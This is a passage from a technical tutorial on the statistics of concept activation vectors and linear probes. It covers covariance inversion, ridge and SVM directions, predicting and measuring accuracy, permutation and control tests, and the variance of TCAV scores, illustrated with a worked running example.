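With a light penalty, 2,048 examples give a worse direction than 100. If the vector becomes less stable as an analyst collects more data, the number of examples may be approaching the number of dimensions (n = d).

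### Inverting an estimated covariance

The dip comes from the inverse of Σ̂. When the true eigenvalues are all 1 and there are two examples per dimension, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of Σ̂ lie between about 0.09 and 2.9. Multiplying by the inverse then amplifies the error in m_c − m_r almost 12 times along the directions that happened to vary least in the sample. As n falls towards d, the smallest eigenvalues approach zero. When n is below d, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the inverse doesn't exist.

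Dobriban and Wager cite Bickel and Levina's 2004 analysis of this failure, which compares the best possible classifier with one that ignores all correlations between activations. When the activations have equal variance, the classifier that ignores correlations is the difference of means. Dobriban and Wager apply Bickel and Levina's bound to activations whose correlation is ρ between neighbours, ρ² at two steps and so on. If the class means are accurate, ignoring the correlations keeps at least (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) of the best classifier's margin, measured in standard deviations. When the best classifier is 99% accurate, the bound guarantees 92% accuracy at ρ = 0.5 but only 60% at ρ = 0.9.

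Strong correlations therefore leave something to gain from a good estimate of Σ. Take a layer made of pairs of activations with a correlation of 0.8, like the pair in the earlier two-dimensional example, and let |δ|² = 4. Dobriban and Wager's formulas give the following accuracies on new inputs:

| Examples per dimension | Linear discriminant (no penalty) | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
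| 10 | 94% | 94% | 82% |
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 77% |
| 1 | 50% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.05 | no inverse | 57% | 57% |

A stronger penalty reduces the variance of w but also turns its target from Σ⁻¹δ towards δ. For classification this turn is a bias, so the best penalty balances variance against bias. Dobriban and Wager show that a light penalty can work very well even at n = d = 500 if the correlations are strong. They give no simple formula for the best value, so an analyst who wants a classifier should choose λ by held-out accuracy.

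Tuning for accuracy can even favour conditions in which the vector is estimated poorly. Dobriban and Wager prove this for ridge regression on numerical outcomes with noise of variance 1. When n = d and the penalty is optimal, the average squared prediction error times the squared error of the vector equals the expected squared length of the true vector. If that squared length is 6 and the variables are uncorrelated with variance 1, the prediction error is 3 and the vector's error is 2. Correlations that reduce the prediction error to 1.5 raise the vector's error to 4, two-thirds of the true vector's expected squared length. This happens because correlated variables make the outcome easier to predict but harder to attribute to particular variables. The theorem does not cover classification, though the same difficulty arises there.

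### When ridge and SVM vectors approach the difference of means

The bottom row of the last table has the same accuracy for ridge regression and the difference of means, and the reason is easiest to see in another form of the ridge solution. Put the centred activations a_i − m in the columns of a matrix A, and let t now hold the labels minus their average. The ridge vector is (AAᵀ + nλI)⁻¹At. Because (AAᵀ + nλI)A = A(AᵀA + nλI), it is also

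w = A(G + nλI)⁻¹t

where G = AᵀA is the n × n matrix of inner products between centred activations. In the running example, the analyst now has to invert a 100 × 100 matrix instead of a 2,048 × 2,048 one.

Suppose the centred activations are nearly perpendicular and equally long. G is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so w is close to a multiple of At. Multiplying out gives

At = (2n_c n_r/n)(m_c − m_r)

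which is the difference of means, whatever the penalty. The classes' different means do not disturb this. They add a multiple of ttᵀ to G, which changes the length of w but not its direction.

In the running example, the random parts of two activations have a typical cosine of only 0.02. Small overlaps among 100 examples still add up, and without a penalty their effect has a simple size. Ridge regression then fits every label exactly, so all concept examples get the same score and so do all non-concept examples. Its vector must be perpendicular to every difference between examples of the same class. These differences span n − 2 dimensions, and w points along the part of m_c − m_r that remains after removing them. If the activations are normal and uncorrelated with equal variances, this removes on average a share (n − 2)/d of the squared length, so

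cos(w, m_c − m_r) ≈ √(1 − (n − 2)/d)

For 100 examples in 2,048 dimensions the cosine is 0.976, an angle of 13 degrees. With 1,000 examples it drops to 0.72.

The SVM behaves similarly. Its vector is a weighted sum of support vectors. When the activations are nearly perpendicular, no example lies much further from the boundary than the others, so in the running example all 100 would usually be support vectors. When they are, an SVM that allows no training errors puts them all at the same distance from the boundary, and its vector is the unpenalised ridge vector. Logistic regression with a very light penalty approaches the same direction. Under these assumptions, the choice of estimator changes the vector's direction by about 13 degrees, while all the estimates are about 56 or 57 degrees from δ.

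### Whether real activations fit

Measured CAVs differ much more than the formula predicts. Schmalwasser and colleagues' Inception-v3 layers average 206,169 dimensions. With that many dimensions and 120 examples, the formula gives an angle of 1.4 degrees between the unpenalised ridge vector and the difference of means. They measured 26 to 36 degrees between SVM and FastCAV vectors, depending on the network. Optimiser noise may account for part of the gap. But their ridge vectors, which need no random optimiser, also varied more between reruns than their FastCAV vectors. If the activations were nearly perpendicular, the two would vary almost equally.

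Correlations between activations are the likely cause. For normal activations, the typical cosine between two centred examples of the same class is 1/√D, where D is the effective dimension of the class covariance. The layer described earlier, with 1,000 activations and pairwise correlations of 0.1, has a D of 91 and a typical cosine of about 0.1. That is too large for a sample of 100, because G has thousands of such entries off its diagonal. If the gap between SVM and FastCAV vectors came only from a lower effective dimension, the formula would give an effective dimension of very roughly 350 to 600, a tiny fraction of the nominal dimension.

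High-dimensional theories of classifiers often rest on a condition called concentration. Schnoor and colleagues assume it for the ridge predictions in *Concept Activation Vectors*. An activation a is concentrated if

P(|φ(a) − E[φ(a)]| ≥ u) ≤ C exp(−(u/σ)^q)

for every u > 0 and every function φ that changes by no more than the distance its input moves. The positive constants C, σ and q must not depend on d. Roughly, any smooth summary of the activation stays close to its average. Normal vectors with identity covariance satisfy the condition, and it survives any further processing that stretches distances by a bounded factor.

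Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures*, apply this property to images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into pictures. The noise is concentrated, so the generated images are too, and so are their activations in an image classifier. As d and n grow, the inner products between these activations behave as if each class were normally distributed. Many standard classifiers then depend only on the class means and covariances. Seddik and colleagues checked the theory with images generated by BigGAN and several classification networks.

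Schnoor and colleagues' proof assumes that inputs arise from concentrated noise, which isn't known to be true of photographs, so the proof does not extend to them. They argue that the framework suits CAVs because network layers stretch distances by a bounded factor. The bound ensures that concentrated inputs produce concentrated activations, but it doesn't guarantee concentration when the inputs lack it, and a large factor makes σ too large to be useful. In their check on ResNet-18, scores for the concept "blue" followed normal curves closely, but the non-concept inputs were pure random noise, which is concentrated by construction.

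Hidden subgroups in a concept set are a more realistic problem. Suppose half the striped pictures in the running example show animals and half show fabric, with the two centres 40 apart. The split may not stand out, because two pictures from the same subgroup are typically 64 apart. But it adds 400 to the variance along the direction between the centres and lowers the effective dimension of Σ_c from 2,048 to 37.

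The analyst can check for such failures directly. Under concentration, all examples of a class lie at nearly the same distance from the class mean, 45 ± 0.7 in the running example. If the distances vary by a factor of two, the condition fails for practical purposes. Equal distances are not enough to establish it, because the two subgroups of striped pictures would both lie about 49 from their joint mean. The analyst could detect this split from the cosines between pictures after subtracting the class mean. These are around 0.16 within a subgroup and around −0.16 between subgroups, compared with about ±0.02 in the running example.

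Schnoor and colleagues take their ridge formulas from Tiomoko's 2021 doctoral thesis. Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Large Dimensional Analysis of Least Squares Support Vector Machines*, study a closely related classifier, which fits the labels by penalised least squares. Schnoor and colleagues also assume that d/n, the ratio of dimensions to examples, tends to a number below 1, but it is 20 in the running example and about 1,700 for the Inception-v3 layers. Dobriban and Wager have formulas that allow such ratios, but they tested them in settings far from 1,700, so a split-half check on the fitted vector is safer than an angle predicted by their formulas.

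## Predicting and measuring classification accuracy

*Concept Activation Vectors*, by Schnoor and colleagues, gives a formula for predicting how often a CAV will classify new inputs correctly, based on the means and covariances of the activations and of the CAV itself. According to the formula, a CAV in high dimensions can classify almost perfectly even when it points far from δ.

### The accuracy formula

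Let a be the activation of a new input from one class, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let w̄ be the average CAV over repeated sampling. Write w = w̄ + e and a = μ + u, where e is the estimation error in the CAV and u is the input's deviation from its class mean. The input's score is then

w · a = w̄ · μ + w̄ · u + μ · e + e · u

The input played no part in fitting the CAV, so e and u are independent. The last three terms therefore average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, and their variances add:

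mean = w̄ · μ

variance = w̄ᵀΣw̄ + μᵀCov(w)μ + tr(Cov(w)Σ)

The term w̄ᵀΣw̄ is the variance of the class along the average CAV, and collecting more examples does not remove it. The term μᵀCov(w)μ is the variance that error in the CAV adds to the score of the class mean. The term tr(Cov(w)Σ) comes from the interaction between the CAV's error and the input's deviation from the class mean. Each dimension adds only a little to this last term, but with thousands of dimensions it can be the largest of the three.

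These results hold for any distributions with finite variances. To calculate accuracy from them, Schnoor and colleagues also assume that the scores of each class are normally distributed. This is often a good approximation because each score is a sum of many weighted activations. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found roughly normal scores within each class for several language models. But if a concept set has subgroups, such as striped animals and striped fabrics, its scores can have two separate peaks.

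Let s_c and s_r be the average scores of the two classes, π_c and π_r the shares of new inputs that belong to them, and η the threshold. The error rate is

π_r P(non-concept score > η) + π_c P(concept score < η)

The best threshold lies where the two normal curves cross, after scaling each by its class's share. If both classes have score variance σ², that point is

η = (s_c + s_r)/2 + (σ²/(s_c − s_r)) log(π_r/π_c)

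When the classes are the same size, the threshold is halfway between their average scores and the accuracy is Φ((s_c − s_r)/(2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the sizes differ, the threshold moves towards the rarer class.

### Centring the activations

A large mean that both classes share inflates μᵀCov(w)μ and makes the predicted accuracy too low. In the running example with 50 examples per class, if every activation averages 1 across the two classes, the shared mean has a squared length of 2,048 and adds about 82 to the variance of the score. This lowers the predicted accuracy from 95% to 90%.

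An analyst would not see this loss in practice. The error in a particular CAV shifts the scores of both classes by the same amount, and a threshold fitted to those scores shifts with them. The formula predicts a loss because it uses one threshold for every possible CAV. Subtracting the midpoint of the two class means from all activations before applying the formula corrects this, and it leaves a difference-of-means CAV unchanged because both class means shift by the same amount.

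### Accuracy and direction in the running example

After centring, the class means are δ/2 and −δ/2. With |δ|² = 36, the average scores are 18 and −18. With n examples per class, Cov(w) is 2/n times the identity matrix, so the three parts of the variance are 36, 18/n and 4,096/n.

| Examples per class | w̄ᵀΣw̄ | μᵀCov(w)μ | tr(Cov(w)Σ) | Accuracy | Cosine with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 1.8 | 410 | 80% | 0.28 |
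| 50 | 36 | 0.4 | 82 | 95% | 0.55 |
| 500 | 36 | 0.04 | 8 | 99.7% | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 36 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 1 |

The last row shows the highest accuracy any classifier can reach here. With 50 examples per class, the CAV's accuracy is within five percentage points of that limit, and the angle between the CAV and δ is 56 degrees.

The accuracy of one particular CAV makes the reason clearer. With equal covariances and a threshold halfway between the class averages, it is

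Φ(w · δ / (2√(wᵀΣw)))

which in the running example equals Φ(3 cos(w, δ)). The classes are so far apart along δ that a vector with just over half of its length in that direction still separates them well. Raising the cosine from 0.55 to 0.90 takes ten times as many examples and improves accuracy by less than five points, so an analyst who stops collecting data when accuracy levels off will stop too early for a good direction.

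The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), another common measure, levels off with even fewer examples. It is the probability that a random concept input scores higher than a random non-concept input, so it needs no threshold. Under the same assumptions it is Φ(w · δ/√(2wᵀΣw)), which is 0.99 with 50 examples per class.

The running example gives every direction the same variance, so its conversion from accuracy to angle does not hold in general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions for language model activations with 8,192 entries. Suppose the running example had the same total variance within each class but an effective dimension of 100, with average variance along δ. Then T and the typical cosine of 0.55 would not change, but tr(Cov(w)Σ) would rise from 82 to about 1,680 and accuracy would drop to 67%.

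### Accurate classifiers with unstable vectors

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used logistic regression to separate sentences on six moral themes, such as fairness and loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. Each theme had 32 training pairs and each layer had 2,048 activations, which are close to the sizes in the running example. In the smaller of the two main models, every theme reached 100% accuracy at some layer, and the lowest accuracy at any layer was 87.5%.

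Reblitz-Richardson then refitted each vector on 200 bootstrap samples and computed its cosine with the vector fitted on the full data. The average cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers. In later layers, it was nearly always above 0.80, which the paper counts as stable.

That limit is lenient. For a difference of means, the expected cosine between a bootstrap vector and the full-data vector is about √(|w|²/(|w|² + T)). Even without any signal, |w|² is about T, so the cosine is about 0.71. A bootstrap cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.66 between the full-data vector and δ. Logistic regression need not follow this formula exactly, but the early-layer vectors could still be far from their long-run average despite their classification accuracy.

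Ying and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied classifiers to datasets other than the ones they were fitted on. For each pair of datasets, they compared the first dataset's classifier with one fitted on the second, and asked whether the similarity of the two vectors predicted the first classifier's AUROC on the second dataset. The ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% of the variation in AUROC. They also computed a cosine weighted by M, the covariance matrix of the second dataset:

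uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu × vᵀMv)

This explained at least 93% in every setting. It ignores differences between two vectors along directions in which the activations hardly vary, because those differences have almost no effect on the scores. The relationship was weaker, at 79%, when the comparison vector was a difference of means.

In the running example, two CAVs from separate samples of 50 per class have an ordinary cosine of 0.31 and a weighted cosine of 0.81. The weighted cosine is the better measure of whether two vectors will classify alike, but it is unsuitable for sensitivity scores because a network's gradient can be large along a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

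### Tests of the formula

Schnoor and colleagues compared predicted and measured results in three settings. The first used synthetic data from two normal distributions, for which they predicted the error rates of ridge regression at different penalties and of the two mean-based estimators. The second used a network with three hidden layers, trained to classify time series made of a sine wave, a linear trend and noise. They compared error rates for the concept "high frequency" at several layers. The third used ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Here they compared the scores for "blue" on test data with the predicted normal curves. The plots show close agreement in all three settings, but the paper gives no accuracy figures.

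Both network tests used pure random noise as the non-concept inputs, which makes them a poor way to find out whether the network encodes "blue". A picture of anything blue also differs from noise in its smooth surfaces, its edges and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A classifier could use any of these without responding to colour, and "red" against noise might give the same accuracy. The analyst could check this by applying the "blue" CAV to blue and red pictures of otherwise similar things. If the CAV cannot separate them, it has learned to separate pictures from noise. Nicolson and colleagues define the non-concept examples as random images of the kind the network normally processes, which avoids the most obvious shortcuts.

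Reblitz-Richardson measured how the choice of non-concept examples affects concept vectors. For six non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment, the average cosine between vectors was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, and 0.53 when all six shared one pool of 40 neutral statements. Some of this increase comes from sampling error in the shared pool, but the vectors may also have picked up a general difference between marked and neutral text. Accuracy peaked at 100% with either set of neutral sentences, so it could not be used to detect the increase.

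### Estimating the inputs to the formula

Using sample averages and covariances in place of the true ones gives bad predictions when dimensions outnumber examples. In the running example with 50 examples per class, using |w|² = 118 in place of |δ|² = 36 makes the predicted accuracy too high, with about one error in 60,000. The sample covariances make the predicted accuracy too low by raising the estimate of tr(Cov(w)Σ) from 82 to about 1,800.

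We can remove both biases by subtracting T from |w|² and estimating the trace from separate halves of the data, as before. If the corrected |δ|² is off by one standard deviation, the predicted accuracy in the running example is 94% or 96% instead of 95%. The prediction is about as precise as testing the CAV on 240 new pictures, provided the scores are normal. The formula is therefore useful for planning how many examples to collect, but a claim about a particular CAV should rest on measured accuracy.

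### Held-out data and cross-validation

Accuracy on the training examples cannot replace accuracy measured on new inputs. Even random labels are separable when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and the CAV contains noise from the examples it was fitted to. In the running example, the average scores of the two training sets differ by about 118, while the average scores of new inputs from the two classes differ by 36.

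The analyst should set aside test examples before fitting anything, and examples from the same video, photograph or speaker must all go on the same side of the split. The test set should be used only once, because choosing the layer, penalty or threshold by test accuracy makes that accuracy too high. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time at each of 16 layers, and the test set has 16 examples. At any given layer, it has a 19% chance of getting all 16 right. If errors at different layers were independent, at least one layer would show 100% accuracy in 96% of such studies. Errors at different layers of one network are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but the test accuracy of the best layer still overstates its true accuracy.

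Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the examples into five parts, fits the CAV on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each fit uses fewer examples than the final CAV, so the result slightly underestimates the final CAV's accuracy. In the running example with 50 examples per class, the expected accuracy is 94% with five folds and 90% with two, compared with 95% for a CAV fitted on the full sample.

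If the analyst also has to choose a penalty, *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests dividing the data into six parts and rotating their roles. In each round, one part is used to choose settings, the next to test and the other four to fit.

### An interval for the accuracy

A small test set leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a CAV classifies 18 of 20 test examples correctly. The usual approximation, the observed share plus or minus two standard errors, runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a share p of N test examples, its limits at 95% confidence are

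(p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))) / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96. For 18 of 20 this gives 70% to 97%, and for 180 of 200 it gives 85% to 93%. A perfect score needs an interval too. Reblitz-Richardson notes that 16 correct out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

The interval assumes independent test examples and covers the accuracy of one fixed CAV. With cross-validation it is only approximate, because the folds share training examples. The interval does not measure how far the vector would move if it were trained on another sample. In the running example, accuracy varies by only about 0.4 percentage points from one CAV to the next, even though the vectors are typically 72 degrees apart.

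To compare two estimators, the analyst should test both on the same examples and look at those where they disagree. Zhu and colleagues use McNemar's test. If only the first estimator is right on b examples and only the second on c, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Suppose that, out of 200 test pictures, only an SVM is right on 12 and only the difference of means is right on 5. The SVM is 3.5 percentage points more accurate, but the statistic is 2.9, so the difference is not significant. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 500 test pictures.

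Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to choose the training set size, based on a worst-case bound for classifiers with finitely many settings. For 4,096 dimensions and a margin of 0.05, they calculate that 40,000 examples are needed. They count the possible classifiers by multiplying the 2³² values allowed for each parameter by the number of parameters, 4,097. The correct count is 2³² raised to the power 4,097, which increases the requirement to about 73 million examples. In their experiments, they reliably detected the differences with the recommended sizes, so the method may work as a rule of thumb, but the bound doesn't justify it. For CAVs, the formula of Schnoor and colleagues gives far more realistic numbers.

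### Unequal class sizes

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. With 50 concept inputs and 450 non-concept inputs in the test set, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Schnoor and colleagues note in *α-TCAV* that such a classifier's error goes to zero as the imbalance grows. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies within each class, so this classifier scores 50% regardless of the class sizes.

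Unequal training sets can also put the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose the running example has 50 concept and 450 non-concept training examples, and the analyst sets the threshold halfway between their average scores. The CAV contains noise from these same examples, which raises the concept average by tr(Σ_c)/n_c = 41 and lowers the non-concept average by tr(Σ_r)/n_r = 4.6. With equal class sizes, the two shifts would cancel at the midpoint. Here they raise the threshold by 18, which puts it at the average score of new concept inputs, so the classifier misses about half of them.

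The table shows the expected results on new inputs with the same 1:9 ratio. All rows but the first use the same CAV direction and differ only in the threshold.

| Threshold | Concept inputs correct | Non-concept inputs correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Halfway between average training scores | 49% | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Through the overall training average (FastCAV) | 100% | 65% | 69% | 83% |
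| Halfway between average held-out scores | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Schnoor and colleagues conclude that FastCAV and the difference of means have exactly the same accuracy, but when the classes differ in size, this holds only if both use the best threshold. The analyst can fix the problem by setting the threshold on held-out scores or by using equal numbers of examples per class throughout. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses equal numbers, with 5,000 examples per class and a midpoint threshold. However, it reports accuracy for a vector corrected by the within-class covariance, while its explanations and conclusions rely on the uncorrected difference of means.

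### Permuting the labels

A permutation test checks whether an accuracy could have arisen by chance. The analyst shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of settings, and records the held-out accuracy. If k of K shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(K + 1). The average accuracy with shuffled labels should be close to chance. If it is clearly higher, information is probably leaking from the training set to the test set.

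*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies this test to classifiers that diagnose dementia from the activations of networks pretrained on brain recordings. For Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls, one network scored 0.836. The average over 100 shuffles was 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.073, and the p-value was 0.0099, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give. For Alzheimer's disease against frontotemporal dementia, two networks had similar scores, 0.687 and 0.670, but their p-values were 0.02 and 0.099. A score of 0.67 can be compatible with chance when there are few participants.

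Each participant contributed many recording segments, so the study gave all of a participant's segments the same shuffled diagnosis. Shuffling the diagnoses segment by segment would have treated the segments as independent and could have made the p-values far too small. For the same reason, an analyst with several frames per video should shuffle labels between videos.

### Control tasks

A permutation test cannot detect a classifier that succeeds by recognising items it has seen before. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for this problem. They studied probes, which is what language researchers call classifiers fitted to a network's activations. Their probes predicted which of 45 categories, such as noun or verb, a word belonged to. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category and used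 it wherever the word appeared, in both training and test sentences. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their categories. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at the first layer of the language model ELMo than at the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, and the probe could have used it to guess the category.

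Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that how to extend them beyond that is less clear. In a typical set of photographs no picture recurs, so giving each one a random label amounts to a permutation test. Control tasks can still be adapted to examples that share a source, such as clips from the same speaker or video. The analyst gives each source a random label and puts clips from every source in both the training and the test set. High accuracy then means that the classifier can recognise sources, and that an ordinary random split would overstate how well it detects the concept.

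*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning. Its classifiers predict which activations will help the model when transplanted, and early positions helped more often than late ones. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so only a classifier that recognises positions can solve it. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so only the effect of position remains. All 50 classifiers at the layers the paper focuses on beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. For CAVs, shuffling within groups can rule out a suspected shortcut in the same way. If striped pictures are more often outdoors, for example, the analyst can shuffle the labels separately among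 outdoor and indoor pictures.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the underlying assumption that only the probe itself can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task and would have ranked as the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations encode which word they belong to, so a method can solve the control task partly by reading the word's identity from them. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the probe merely memorised the labels.

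### Conclusions that accuracy supports

High held-out accuracy, with a suitable contrast and balanced classes, is evidence that a linear classifier can detect the concept from the layer's activations. *LG-CAV* (2024) also uses test accuracy to estimate whether a CAV faithfully represents its concept. High accuracy does not guarantee this, since a vector 56 degrees from δ reaches 95% accuracy in the running example.

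A layer can encode a concept even when a CAV's accuracy is low. Suppose the class means in the running example were three standard deviations apart instead of six. The best classifier would be right 93% of the time, but a CAV from 10 examples per class would be right only 59% of the time. Before concluding that a layer lacks a concept, the analyst should check whether accuracy is still rising with more examples. The layer may also encode the concept in a way that no linear classifier can detect.

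High accuracy also does not show that the network learned the concept in training. Hewitt and Liang fitted their linear probe to a version of ELMo whose upper layers had random weights, and the probe was still 96.3% accurate. An analyst who wants to attribute accuracy to training should fit the same classifier to an untrained copy of the network and report the difference in accuracy.

Finally, a network may encode a concept that it doesn't use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Testing whether a network uses a concept requires sensitivity scores, or changing the activations and observing the effect on the network's output.

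## Computing TCAV scores from an uncertain vector

A sensitivity score depends on the CAV only through its inner product with the gradient, so only the part of the CAV's error along the gradient affects the score. The sensitivity score can therefore be precise even when the CAV is far from δ. But a TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, and that sign can stay unstable no matter how much data the analyst collects.

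### The variance of a sensitivity score

Write z for the gradient ∇h_k(f(x)) at one input, so that the sensitivity score is S = z · w. The network is fixed, so z is the same in every run, and

Var(S) = zᵀCov(w)z

For the difference of means, the variance of S is zᵀΣ_c z/n_c + zᵀΣ_r z/n_r. Its square root, τ, is the standard error of S. The mean of S over repeated sampling is the true sensitivity, μ = z · δ.

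In the running example with 50 examples per class, a gradient of length 1 gives the estimated sensitivity a variance of 0.04, so τ is 0.2. The variance is this small because the total of 81.9 is spread over 2,048 directions, and only the one along the gradient affects the score. If the gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with δ, the true sensitivity is 0.6, which is three standard errors above zero. The estimate then has the right sign in 99.9% of samples, even though the CAV is 56 degrees from δ. A gradient in a random direction would typically have a cosine of 0.022 and a true sensitivity of 0.13. The estimate would then have the wrong sign in about 25% of samples with 50 examples per class, and in about 2% with 500.

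Correlated activations can make the error much larger. In the earlier layer of 1,000 activations with pairwise correlations of 0.1, a gradient of length 1 that weights all activations equally has a standard error of 2.0.

Since S is a linear function of w, its variance falls as 1/n_r whenever the covariance of the CAV does. Wenkmann and Garreau prove this for logistic regression and confirm the decline in ResNet-50 for a picture of a zebra.

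### Why the sign can undo the gain

If S is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, TCAV counts the input as 1 with probability p = Φ(μ/τ) and as 0 otherwise, so the variance of the count is p(1 − p). More data shrinks τ, so p approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative, and in both cases the variance approaches 0.

When μ is zero, the sensitivity approaches zero as the sample grows, but its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative at every sample size. So p stays at one half and the variance at 1/4, the highest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

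An input whose gradient is exactly zero has a score of zero in every run, so TCAV always counts it as not positive. If the layer has no effect on the output for any picture in a class, the TCAV score is 0 in every run, which an analyst could mistake for strong evidence against the concept.

### When a whole class is unstable

A class score is the fraction of inputs whose estimated sensitivity is positive. Averaging over many inputs doesn't cancel the error in the CAV, because they all share it. Suppose two inputs have true sensitivities of zero, and their estimated sensitivities have a correlation of ρ over repeated sampling. The covariance between their 0-or-1 counts is then arcsin(ρ)/(2π), whatever the sample size. Wenkmann and Garreau use this constant covariance to explain why the variance of a TCAV score can stop falling as the sample grows. They call inputs with sensitivity at or near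 zero "borderline points".

However, only inputs exactly at zero have this lasting effect, because an input near zero has a consistent sign once τ is small enough. The variance plateaus permanently only if a fixed share q of the class has nonzero gradients exactly perpendicular to the average CAV. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the variance levels off at q²/4.

True sensitivities are more likely to be spread smoothly around zero. The unstable inputs are then those whose true sensitivity is within a few standard errors of zero. Their share shrinks in proportion to the standard error τ, which falls as 1/√N for N examples. If f is the density of true sensitivities at zero, an error e common to all inputs moves a fraction of about f × e of them across zero. The variance of the class score is therefore about f²τ², which falls as 1/N, as the variance of the CAV does.

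Suppose the gradients for the zebra pictures in the running example share a large component perpendicular to δ but differ in their component along δ. Let their true sensitivities be normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5, so that 58% are positive.

| Examples per class | Standard error of one sensitivity | Inputs within one standard error of zero | Standard deviation of the TCAV score |
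|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.063 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 3% | 0.016 |

TCAV scores can be much less stable at the layer just before the output. The class output is a linear function of that layer's activations, so every input has the same gradient. The directional derivatives therefore all have the same sign, and the TCAV score is always 0 or 1. If the concept has no effect on the class, the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 regardless of sample size.

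### The plateaus in practice

Wenkmann and Garreau measured the variance of TCAV scores in the same experiments as the variance of the vectors, with 10 to 300 random examples and a fixed concept set. They conclude that in most settings the variance of the scores stays roughly constant as random examples are added, while that of the vectors falls. Their fitted curves, again of the form a/n_r + b, are more mixed. The last two columns give the factor by which each variance falls from 10 to 300 random examples, according to these curves.

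| Layer | Estimator | a | b | Fall in TCAV variance | Fall in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Logistic | 0.0396 | 0.00134 | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Hinge | 0.0168 | 0.00307 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Difference of means | 0.0429 | 0.00033 | 9.8 times | 21 times |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | Logistic | 0.0784 | 0.00058 | 10 times | 7.5 times |
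| ResNet-50, layer3 | Difference of means | 0.0548 | 0.00015 | 17 times | 30 times |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | Logistic | 0.295 | 0.00654 | 4.8 times | 3.9 times |
| BERT, encoder layer 2 | Difference of means | 0.160 | 0.00027 | 20 times | 30 times |

Wenkmann and Garreau report the same constants for the hinge loss as for Concept Activation Regions, both at ResNet-50's layer3 and in BERT, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

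The plateau is highest for the estimators whose vectors also stop improving. With the difference of means, the TCAV variance falls 10- to 20-fold on the same networks and classes. The estimators differ even more at BERT's encoder layer 4, where b is 0.0226 for logistic regression and practically zero for the difference of means. The comparison isn't conclusive because each estimator has its own borderline inputs, but much of the plateau seems to come from the vectors rather than the sign. The sign may still contribute at ResNet-50's layer2, where the TCAV variance falls by a smaller factor than T for all three estimators.

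The size of the plateau also matters. A b of 0.00134 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion. On the census network, the hinge plateaus lie between 0.05 and 0.10. These correspond to standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.31, so consecutive runs could easily give scores of 0.7 and 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues also found a similar result with bird photographs. As the number of examples rose from 40 to 400, the variance of class scores fell for every method they tried, including ordinary TCAV, but generally more slowly than the variance of the CAVs. They attribute the slower decline to the nonlinear scoring and the use of one CAV for all inputs.

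### Splitting a fixed budget

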